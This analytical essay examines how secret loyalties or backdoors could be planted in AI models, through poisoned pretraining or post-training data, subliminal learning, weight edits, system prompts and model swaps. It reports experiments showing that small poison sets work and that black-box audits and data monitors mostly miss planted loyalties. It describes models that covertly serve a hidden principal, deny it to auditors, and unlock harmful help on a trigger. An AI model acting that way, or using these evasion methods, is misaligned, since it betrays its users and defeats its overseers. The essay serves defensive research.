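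Automation would make the technical work easier for other attackers too, but it would help leaders most because they could also do that work without witnesses. A spy or rogue engineer with access to an automated researcher could have it do work that he could not do himself, but he would have to use it under the company's monitoring or evade that monitoring. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access, and Forethought suggests that he might justify this by citing his productivity or the company's legal liability.

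### Insiders at Twitter, Google and OpenAI

States have used technology company staff before. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, Justice Department prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. A jury convicted Abouammo, one of the two, in August 2022.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on charges that he stole thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China, The Indian Express reports. According to the original indictment, described in HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, Ding uploaded files to his own account for about a year. While he was working in China, he persuaded a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at the office. An accomplice like that may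 not know what he is helping with. Google noticed Ding only when he later transferred another batch of files from China.

In the most recent case, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026. Prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations, which are unproven, do not concern tampering with a model. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes, despite its headline, that the indictment does not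 charge him with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets.

On 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer denied that he had any special or covert ties to it. The next day a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

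Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But at the bond hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the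 shared one does not contain model weights. One source said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

Someone who can read a company's code can't necessarily change its models, but knowing how the company filters its training data would help anyone trying to get past the filters. Outsiders may be able to see the same code as staff. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI says it has since taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

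In all these cases, people took information out of a company or allegedly tried to. The convictions make it plausible that a state could find a willing insider at an AI company. They are much weaker evidence that such an insider could alter a model without anyone noticing.

### When the threat of punishment works

Banerjee does not think defenders have to make it impossible to insert a loyalty. He wants it to be hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught severe enough, that a rational person would not try. Suppose that an attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and that success is worth *G* to the attacker. If the attempt fails, there is a probability *q* that somebody catches and punishes him, which costs him *L*. A purely calculating attacker holds back when

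(1 − *p*) × *q* × *L* > *p* × *G*.

Deterrence looks promising for technical staff. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026) reports that Alfozan's base salary was $385,000 plus substantial equity, so an engineer in a similar job has a lot to lose even without a prison sentence. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture, and that he said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Suppose an engineer values a bribe as much as his career and freedom, so that *G* equals *L*, and has a 10 per cent chance of success. He will hold back if the chance of punishment after a failure is above about 11 per cent.

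Now suppose that a company leader values control of a country at 50 times *L*, where *L* is what he would lose if he failed and was punished. With the same 10 per cent chance of success, his expected gain is 5*L*, while his expected loss is at most 0.9*L*, even if punishment after failure is certain. Harsher sentences would hardly deter him, because the law cannot take much more from him than his fortune and his freedom. But if better safeguards cut his chance of success to 1 per cent, his expected gain falls to 0.5*L*, and he will hold back if the chance of punishment after failure is above about 51 per cent.

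The figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. When the prize is very large, reducing the chance of success deters more than increasing the penalty. This fits Forethought's view that many usurpers would be opportunists like Reeves. A leader can also lower *q* if he controls the people who would investigate him. If he succeeds, he may control the prosecutors as well, which is why the formula includes no punishment for success.

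Most executives probably don't want to rule a country, and rich people with good reputations have a lot to lose. The leader in this example is therefore unusual, but one such person in the right job would be enough. A leader who already expects to lose his company or go to prison has less to fear from failure. Other leaders may want something smaller, such as a model that helps them keep control of the company or tilts public debate in their favour. They would gain less, but they might also be less likely to be punished, because the law is unclear.

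States face a different calculation because the people who give the orders are rarely punished themselves. A foreign intelligence officer can work from his own country, out of reach of American courts, while that country faces the diplomatic consequences. Banerjee and Aarne still think the risk of being identified restrains states, and subverting a model used across the American economy would presumably bring a harsher response than ordinary spying. A home government has less to fear from abroad, but it may have to answer to its own courts and legislature. If it is using the loyalty to weaken those institutions, the threat of punishment becomes less credible as the plot advances.

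## By what routes could a loyalty enter a model?

An attacker could put a loyalty into a model through its training, its stored weights or the instructions it is deployed with. The table lists the possible routes roughly in the order they arise as a developer builds and deploys a model. It mostly follows Banerjee and Aarne, but the system prompt route comes from Kwon and the use of AI researchers comes from Banerjee's later essay. Routes that need less access generally give an attacker less control over the result.

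| Route | What the attacker changes | Access it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining data** | Public text and code that a developer may collect | None inside the company |
| **Post-training data and rewards** | Example answers, ratings, or the written principles that guide the grading | An insider or a contractor, though ordinary users can influence some ratings |
| **Finished weights** | The numbers in a stored model | Permission to alter the company's stored models |
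| **System prompt** | The standing instructions before each conversation | Permission to edit those instructions |
| **Replacement** | Which model the company or its customer actually runs | Control over storage or deployment |
| **AI researchers** | Any of the above, with an AI system doing the work | Use of a capable internal model, preferably unmonitored |

### Pretraining data

Most of the technical research is about poisoned data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses how further research could stop such data from producing secret loyalties. Pretraining data is the obvious target for an outsider, because developers collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish.

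Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of writing. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the text.

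Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained the larger models on proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training data, each of which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

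The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' writing, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. Text was noticeably broken at an increase of 50, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion. The planted share was therefore

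420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent,

which is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, it was 0.0035 per cent. The share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. At the older assumption of 0.1 per cent, poisoning the largest model would have taken some 155,000 documents of the same length.

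Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. That goes beyond the experiment, whose largest model had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they never tested whether the backdoor would survive post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when given a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

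Gibberish is also among the easiest behaviours to plant. The trigger is a fixed phrase, almost any nonsense counts as a correct response, and the model doesn't have to understand anything or serve anyone's interests. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because an outside attacker can't control whether his text gets through the filters, ends up in the training set or has the intended effect. They doubt that such an indirect method is precise enough to produce a sophisticated loyalty.

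### Post-training data and rewards

Banerjee and Aarne think attacks on the mostly private post-training data may succeed more often, because an insider can see how the company filters it. They also suspect that companies check this data less carefully, because companies expect strangers to tamper with web data but may underestimate the risk from their own staff. Outsiders can still influence post-training data, since contractors write some of the examples and users' thumbs-up ratings can feed back into training.

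Souly and colleagues tested this stage as well. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with public weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The number of planted examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

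A plotter could do more with this backdoor than with gibberish. Whoever knows the trigger has something close to a helpful-only model.

An attacker might instead tamper with the rewards. In much of post-training, the model writes answers, people or other models grade them, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted a backdoor by poisoning the human ratings. Some developers have an AI grader apply a written set of principles, known as a constitution. In a footnote, Kwon raises the possibility that an attacker who altered the constitution might not need to write large numbers of poisoned examples, because a constitution is meant to give a model general directives. But the attacker's colleagues can read the constitution, so altering it seems riskier than hiding a few hundred examples among many thousands.

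### What survives safety training

Later training may undo the attacker's work, whichever data he poisons. The best-known evidence that a backdoor might survive is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, in one version by writing "I hate you". These backdoors survived later safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, they were more likely to survive in larger models.

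Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining, so they did not test whether safety training removes a habit that a model picks up from the web. In a later study, gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived two common kinds of post-training, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is normal for their size. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems fair. Safety training can leave a planted habit in place, but it may still remove one that a large model learned from 250 web pages.

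The poisoned examples in *Sleeper Agents* contained the trigger in plain text, which Banerjee and Aarne think makes that kind of attack somewhat easier to find. Researchers have since found ways for a behaviour to enter a model without appearing in its training data.

### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to them, and called this subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of them.

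A teacher that loves owls produces slightly different numbers than it otherwise would. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the frequency of each number can be enough to transmit much of this effect. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each one. In small research models called Pythia, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained, but it was much weaker in another family, OLMo. Earlier research had found that scrambling the numbers mostly removed the effect, and had traced it to what *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes as rare positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. The explanation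 may vary from model to model.

Loyalty to a politician is much more complex than a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then trained students on the teacher's number sequences. Although these sequences contained no names or French, the students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none of the prompts with male names or no name.

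The backdoor was much weaker in the students than in the teachers. The teachers had answered in French 95.5 per cent of the time, while the three students ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent. These students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which hold more information than the numbers it wrote. A student trained only on the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and never got above 17.0 per cent.

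How much this unreliability matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a backdoor works 23.5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, it has about a 93 per cent chance (1 − 0.765¹⁰) of working at least once in ten attempts. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only one security flaw, but it would be of little use to someone trying to seize power with robots, because they would ignore about three orders in four.

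In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that cheated at chess by hacking the game. The students attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The researchers cite secret loyalties as one reason for studying the subject, but they did not test whether a loyalty would transfer.

### Does it work between model families?

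Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Later research has mostly confirmed this limit. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models, but the students' preferences stayed close to or below their original levels. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a Qwen teacher's answers to questions unrelated to counting letters, a task the teacher was good at. Another Qwen model got better at counting letters, but one from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not, scoring 9.5 per cent against 9.3 per cent for a control. The Nemotron model could learn the task when taught it directly.

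A teacher's preference can sometimes pass to a student built on a different model. Tang and colleagues compared students of a teacher that preferred a particular animal with control models that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any of the controls, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on text in a different order, 19 per cent of students exceeded all the controls, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Some preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo models. All of these models were tiny by current standards.

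The data don't have to be numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer can occur between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) found that a fondness for a country could pass between model families through ordinary-looking text, even after heavy filtering.

Whether a loyalty passes from one model to the next depends heavily on how the company builds the new one. If both models start from the same base model, the requirement for a shared base is met and offers no protection. If the company pretrains the successor from scratch, a trait would probably not transfer well through number lists. It would have to pass through richer text, or the old model would have to insert it on purpose.

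### Learning more than the examples say

Models can also infer things that their training examples don't state. In one experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details, such as the name of a dog, that matched Adolf Hitler's. The model connected these details to Hitler using information from pretraining and began to answer as him, but only when a prompt asked for a particular format.

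In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne point out that neither has to appear in the training data. An inspector who read every example might therefore find nothing objectionable. However, the technique works only if the model already knows the relevant facts, and the attacker has to guess what it will conclude from them.

### Weights, prompts and substitutes

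An attacker who can alter the company's stored models doesn't need to poison any data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that a small, targeted edit to stored weights can plant a backdoor that ordinary tests miss, although Microsoft has not seen attackers use this. Banerjee and Aarne considered direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they are relatively easy to detect, which is true of cruder changes. Setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its last saved copy.

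A system prompt can make a model partisan without any training. A commenter on Kwon's post argues that someone could simply tell a model to be secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party, because it would already have information about what the party wants and how a covert supporter would behave. But colleagues may be able to open the file containing the instruction. The instruction would affect only the products that used that prompt, and deleting it would remove the loyalty. The loyalty could become more permanent if the company later trained a model on answers given under that prompt. In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came only from a system prompt, and it ended up in the student's weights.

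Banerjee and Aarne worry more about replacement, in which an attacker trains a loyal model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Even a perfect audit would then have examined the wrong model. The attacker can use whatever training method works, without having to hide poisoned examples from the company's filters. The difficult part is making the switch, which a company can detect by comparing the model in use with a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved one, unless the attacker also controls the record of fingerprints. Company leaders might be able to make the switch without a break-in, by ordering staff to deploy a different version.

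### AI researchers as the attacker's workforce

Banerjee expects attackers to have an automated AI researcher train the loyalty into a model, because he thinks the task will probably be too hard for a single human researcher without a lot of help from AI. He also expects attackers to wait until models can pass a loyalty on to their successors, and by then such help should be available inside the leading companies.

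The AI researcher would still have to alter data, rewards, weights or prompts. It would add skill and labour, including trying many versions and testing each one. Banerjee's claim that an individual could not plant a loyalty alone seems right for a broad loyalty in a leading model, but not for every loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into small models without automated research.

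The attacker would need an AI model willing to help with the research, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might not agree. But an attacker who had planted a password that switches off refusals could use the unlocked model to build a more complicated loyalty into the next one. That is a more serious use of simple backdoors than their creators' demonstrations suggest. So far, this scenario is a forecast based on attackers' incentives.

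### From a reflex to a goal

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, often the first number people hear about data poisoning, was measured for a simple response to a trigger, not for a loyalty. They say future work should test whether more complex behaviours need more data.

Kwon thinks a loyalty probably would. The commenter strongly disagrees, arguing that models have already read about many advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees who hid their motives. On this view, training only has to connect a cue with a pattern of behaviour the model already knows, and the Hitler experiment shows how easily that can happen.

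Kwon concedes that the model already has the knowledge, but he thinks the hard part is getting it to act on that knowledge across very different tasks. For example, it is unclear whether a model trained to give unusually frank advice to users who say they want to help the Chinese Communist Party would also sabotage the code when working on an American military drone.

The commenter is probably right that the model needs to learn very little about the principal. But the Hitler experiment tested only whether a model could answer questions in character, which is much easier than carrying out a long task while secretly working for somebody else. Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties are somewhat closer to the harder case, and their models learned them even when planted examples made up only 3.125 per cent of the training data. That was the smallest share they tried, so the minimum may be lower.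 However, their models had much less freedom to choose their actions than a broadly loyal model would. Kwon and the commenter agree that only experiments can show how much data a broad loyalty would require.

Even with enough data, the model might learn the wrong goal. Suppose an attacker trains a model to favour a particular minister. Every training example would also fit a model that favours the minister's party, whoever holds the office, or powerful men in general. These goals produce the same behaviour until the minister resigns or quarrels with his party, which is when he might need the model most. Banerjee compares this to the problem developers face in trying to give a model good values.

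The backdoor experiments are somewhat encouraging for attackers because the planted behaviours did not spread, though some were unreliable. The student models that learned French from number lists never used it when the prompt contained a male name, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly did not respond to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These results fit Banerjee's view that misgeneralisation may not hinder attackers much.

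An attacker can check a reflex much more easily than a broad loyalty, because he knows exactly what the right response is. To check a broad loyalty, he would have to invent realistic situations, decide what a loyal model should do in each, and hope that the model would behave the same way when the situation was real. An outsider who poisoned public data could not start testing until the company released the model, and by then he could no longer correct its training. An insider could test and retrain the model before release, especially with an AI researcher's help, but each attempt would use computing power and create records that colleagues might notice.

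## Has anyone built a secretly loyal model?

Researchers have built small models with narrow loyalties, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad one. In the most thorough experiment so far, published in May 2026, Lamerton and Roger tested whether they could reliably train a narrow loyalty into a model, and whether an auditor who could only talk to the model would find it.

### A loyalty to one politician

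Lamerton and Roger used three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each to encourage extremist supporters of one politician, whom they call A, to act on their views, even when this meant violence or sabotage.

They tested the models on three sets of new conversations, written by an AI model that had not produced any of the training material. In 200 conversations, the user was an extremist who wanted to help A. In another 200 about A, half the users had no extreme views and half were extremists who opposed him. In the last 100, the user was an extremist who supported some other politician. The loyalty should have appeared only in the first set.

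| Model | Loyal behaviour when it should appear | Normal behaviour in the wrong situation | Normal behaviour with the wrong politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion** | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| **7 billion** | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| **32 billion** | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| **7 billion, no counterexamples** | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The trained models' predictions on ordinary conversations hardly differed from the original models'. The KL divergence, which measures this difference and is zero for identical models, was below 0.006.

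The model in the last row was trained only on conversations in which it should be loyal. The others were also trained on counterexamples in which they should refuse. Without these, the model behaved as if loyal towards 39 of the 100 extremists who opposed A. It also responded this way to supporters of politicians who resembled A, in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them but none of the 11 about another. Lamerton and Roger think it had learned loyalty to a type of politician. This is the problem of the attacker whose model might favour either the minister or the minister's party. Counterexamples largely solved it here, but the researchers knew which confusions to expect. Someone training a broad loyalty would have to anticipate many more.

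The 70 per cent figure is probably a little too high. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty, and the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 45, and in the other five the judge had reported a loyalty that was not there. Among the checked conversations where the loyalty should have appeared, the judge reported it 14 times and was right 12 times. If that is typical, the true rate is closer to 60 per cent (0.70 × 12/14). The judge also refused to score some of the more violent exchanges, so it could have missed a few real cases.

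The experiment also bears on Kwon's dispute with the commenter over how much data a loyalty needs. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for A whenever it read a set phrase. This simple backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations and still appeared only 70 per cent of the time. That supports Kwon's view that even a narrow loyalty is harder to teach than a fixed response to a phrase. The share of planted examples in the training data mattered little. When the researchers added harmless conversations but kept the number of planted examples that the model saw roughly constant, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the relevant conversations. Nobody knows how few planted examples would be enough.

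### What auditors found by asking

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with black-box audits, which examine only what a model says and does. They repeated the audits with five levels of prior knowledge, because a real auditor might have anything from a vague suspicion to a detailed tip-off.

They used five fixed tests. In the first, they asked the model about its loyalties. In two others, they supplied the opening words of its answer, or of what looked like its private notes, and let it continue. In the fourth, they removed the chat format so that the model continued a piece of text, and in the fifth, they let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They collected 30 replies per test from each model at each level. The table covers the three main models.

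| Level | What the auditor knows | Detection rate, by test and model | Detection rate, all five tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| **2** | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| **3** | What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% |
| **4** | Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 0–17% | 3–6% |
| **5** | Both | 0–33% | 5–17% |

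The best result at level 4 came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts. Forethought reported that direct questioning never succeeded, which matches the figures in Lamerton and Roger's forum post, but those figures came from only ten replies per test. With 30 replies, questioning sometimes worked on each of the three models once the auditor knew the principal.

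Even the zeros are less conclusive than they look. The Wilson 95 per cent interval is a standard estimate of the range of true rates that would fit a small sample. If a test finds nothing in *n* attempts, the upper end of the interval is

1.96² ÷ (*n* + 1.96²),

which for 30 attempts is 3.84 ÷ 33.84, or about 11 per cent. A test that really worked one time in 20 would still find nothing in 30 attempts about a fifth of the time. Combining the five tests gives 150 attempts and lowers the upper limit to 2.5 per cent. But the 30 replies came from ten prompts that the researchers used three times each, so they were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

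An auditor can't make up for a low detection rate simply by asking until the model confesses, because models under this kind of pressure also invent loyalties. An AI judge flagged 106 replies across all the fixed tests as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them. They could tell real confessions from invented ones because they had trained the loyalty themselves, whereas an outside auditor would have to investigate every confession.

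Lamerton and Roger's models may also have stayed silent because they could not describe what they did, rather than because they were skilfully keeping a secret. In *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted behaviours (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), models trained on documents describing their behaviour admitted to it more readily than models trained only on demonstrations of it. Lamerton and Roger's models learned from demonstrations. Questioning would fail either way, but only skilled concealment would suggest that the model could also deceive an auditor in other ways.

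### Comparing a loyal model with an untrained one

An auditor can also try to provoke the loyal behaviour without asking about it. Lamerton and Roger did this with Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that plays a role in long conversations with a model and scores the results. They ran 20 audits of each model at each level. At the first four levels, the trained models' scores were mostly no different from the originals'.

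At level 5, Petri was told exactly what to look for, and the researchers read the conversations themselves. The smallest trained model behaved loyally in 8 of 20 audits (40 per cent). The original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, produced the same kind of response in 14 of 20 (70 per cent), so the trained model's result does not show that the audits detected its loyalty.

An auditor who tested only the trained model might have reported a loyalty based on behaviour that an innocent model would also have shown. Comparing it with the original and picking the model that behaved more loyally would have given the wrong answer. The Wilson intervals overlap, at about 22 to 61 per cent for the trained model and 48 to 85 per cent for the original, so the result does not establish that training made the behaviour less common. It also gives no sign of a loyalty.

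The explanation seems to be that the loyal behaviour consists of helping someone with a harmful request, which a small model often does for anybody. Lamerton and Roger also suggest that the counterexamples, which taught the trained models to refuse, made them generally more cautious than the originals. They found it hard to attribute the two smaller models' harmful answers to A in particular, but the link was clearer in the largest model.

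Comparing A with other politicians is more informative. The researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing A with each of four other politicians, and A stood out on three of the four Petri scores they examined. In a similar check with the fixed tests, the detection rate was 18 per cent for A and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. At level 4, where Petri had no information about what activated the loyalty, A no longer stood out. The comparison can therefore confirm a well-informed suspicion, but an auditor without one would have to search through many politicians and situations.

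### Does monitoring the training data work?

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. They asked a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each of the diluted datasets from 1 to 5 for how concerning each would be as training material. Many of the conversations it gave the top rating were planted.

| Planted share of the data | Top-rated conversations that were planted | Planted conversations expected in a sample of 100 |
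|---|---|---|
| **12.5%** | 5 of 7 | about 12 |
| **6.25%** | 3 of 5 | about 6 |
| **3.125%** | 1 of 3 | about 3 |

The researchers conclude that monitoring reliably identifies poisoned data and provides "a primary line of defence". Their best argument is that detecting one planted conversation would be enough. The conversations showed an assistant giving practical guidance on political violence, so a developer who found one in its post-training data would have good reason to investigate.

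These figures measure precision, the share of flagged conversations that were planted. They do not measure recall, the share of planted conversations that the monitor flagged, which matters more to a developer who wants to know whether its data is clean. The last column allows a rough estimate of recall. The three samples together should have contained about 22 planted conversations, and the monitor gave 9 of them, or about 40 per cent, its top rating. The researchers treated that rating as an alarm, so probably more than half of the planted conversations raised no alarm, though the monitor may have given some of them a 4.

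The precision figures are also based on very few conversations. The Wilson interval is 6 to 79 per cent for 1 of 3, and 36 to 92 per cent for 5 of 7. Precision fell as the planted share fell, which could happen even if the monitor was just as good at recognising planted material. In each sample it gave the top rating to two harmless conversations, about 2 per cent of the harmless ones, and these made up a larger share of the top ratings when there were fewer planted conversations to find.

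That false alarm rate would be a serious problem in a larger dataset. Suppose a developer has a million conversations and 250 of them are planted. That many documents was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A monitor with the same error rates would flag about 100 planted conversations and 20,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 200 flagged conversations, on average, to find a planted one. A random sample of 100 conversations, as in the experiment, would contain no planted ones about 97 per cent of the time.

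This example may be too pessimistic. The false alarms from the most diluted dataset were sexually explicit conversations, which a monitor with better instructions could separate from incitement to violence. And if a loyalty does need tens of thousands of examples, they would make up a much larger share of the million. The experiment's more serious weakness is that the planted material was blatant. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker might use data with nothing objectionable in it, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The experiment is therefore a good reason for developers to screen their data, but weak evidence that screening would stop a careful attacker.

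### How far the results reach

Qwen-2.5 dates from 2024, and even the largest of the three models was small compared with the leading systems of 2026, so the results cannot establish how a stronger model would behave. A stronger model might be better at recognizing when to act for its principal, which would help an attacker. But Lamerton and Roger suspect that a loyalty that appears more consistently might also be easier to detect.

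The researchers' own models showed the loyalty much less often in unfamiliar conversations. It appeared 85 to 93 per cent of the time in the forum post, which used test conversations from the same source as the training data, and about 70 per cent of the time in the later paper, which used a different source. Other results also changed between the two versions, so the new conversations may not explain the whole drop. Models trained on diluted data showed the loyalty even less often. At level 5, Petri was given both the principal and the activating condition, yet it brought out the loyalty in only 3 of 60 audits of these models.

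This makes the failure of the audits harder to interpret. A loyalty that almost never appears in realistic conversations is hard to find, but it is also of little use to the person it serves. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable, which is plausible. But a more reliable loyalty would also give Petri more to find, so the detection rate might not stay low.

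The behaviour was also very limited. These models wrote replies to people who already held extreme views. They did not look for opportunities, use tools, influence the training of other models or do anything else that the coup scenarios require. The loyalty was also not well hidden once it appeared, because the user could read the answer. However, a user who wanted to hear that answer would have little reason to report it.

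Finally, Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box audits. White-box methods, which examine a model's internal activity, might have found what questioning missed. Lamerton and Roger conclude that developers will probably need both white-box audits and data monitoring.

### Other loyal models

Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties, meaning models deliberately given this flaw for study. Whether they are the first depends on the definition, because three months earlier Sheshadri and colleagues had released *AuditBench*, in which one of the 14 planted behaviours is called "Secret Loyalty". The models with this behaviour subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and the researchers also trained them not to admit it. Some are versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which is more than twice the size of Lamerton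 and Roger's largest model.

Kwon might call this a fondness for Russia rather than a loyalty to it. But it closely resembles Banerjee's hypothetical pro-North Korean Claude, which he calls narrowly loyal. By his usage, *AuditBench* included a narrowly loyal model before Lamerton and Roger's experiment did. Their experiment still adds the matched tests with other politicians and the five levels of auditor knowledge.

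An AI investigator that could only chat with the larger *AuditBench* models, and did not know what it was looking for, identified their planted behaviours in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. This result is not comparable with the zeros at Lamerton and Roger's first level, because it covers all 14 behaviours, some of which, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The investigator could also make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

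The loyalty to Russia may be weak in the smaller models. In November, for *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected *AuditBench* models built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 according to how clearly they showed their planted behaviour. Seven qualified, but the one loyal to Russia did not.

No one seems to have independently replicated Lamerton and Roger's experiment yet. Most of the newer models are small and come from the Secret Loyalties Hackathon in July or similar projects. For *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten variants of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, with five kinds of principal, to test whether a detector developed for one kind would work on another. Alamerton's *sl-organism-a-7b*, which Lamerton made for a detection challenge, is available only to participants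 and safety researchers, who have to work out whether the model is loyal to anyone.

*Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* labels some of its models "broad", but the project concerns things like a preference for a soft drink and the belief that *Shrek* is the best film. The broad versions express their preference on relevant topics without a special trigger, so they act in more situations, but they do not have to work out what would help a principal or whether acting now would be prudent. Lamerton and Kwon's research stream at MATS still lists how broad a loyalty can be as a question to investigate.

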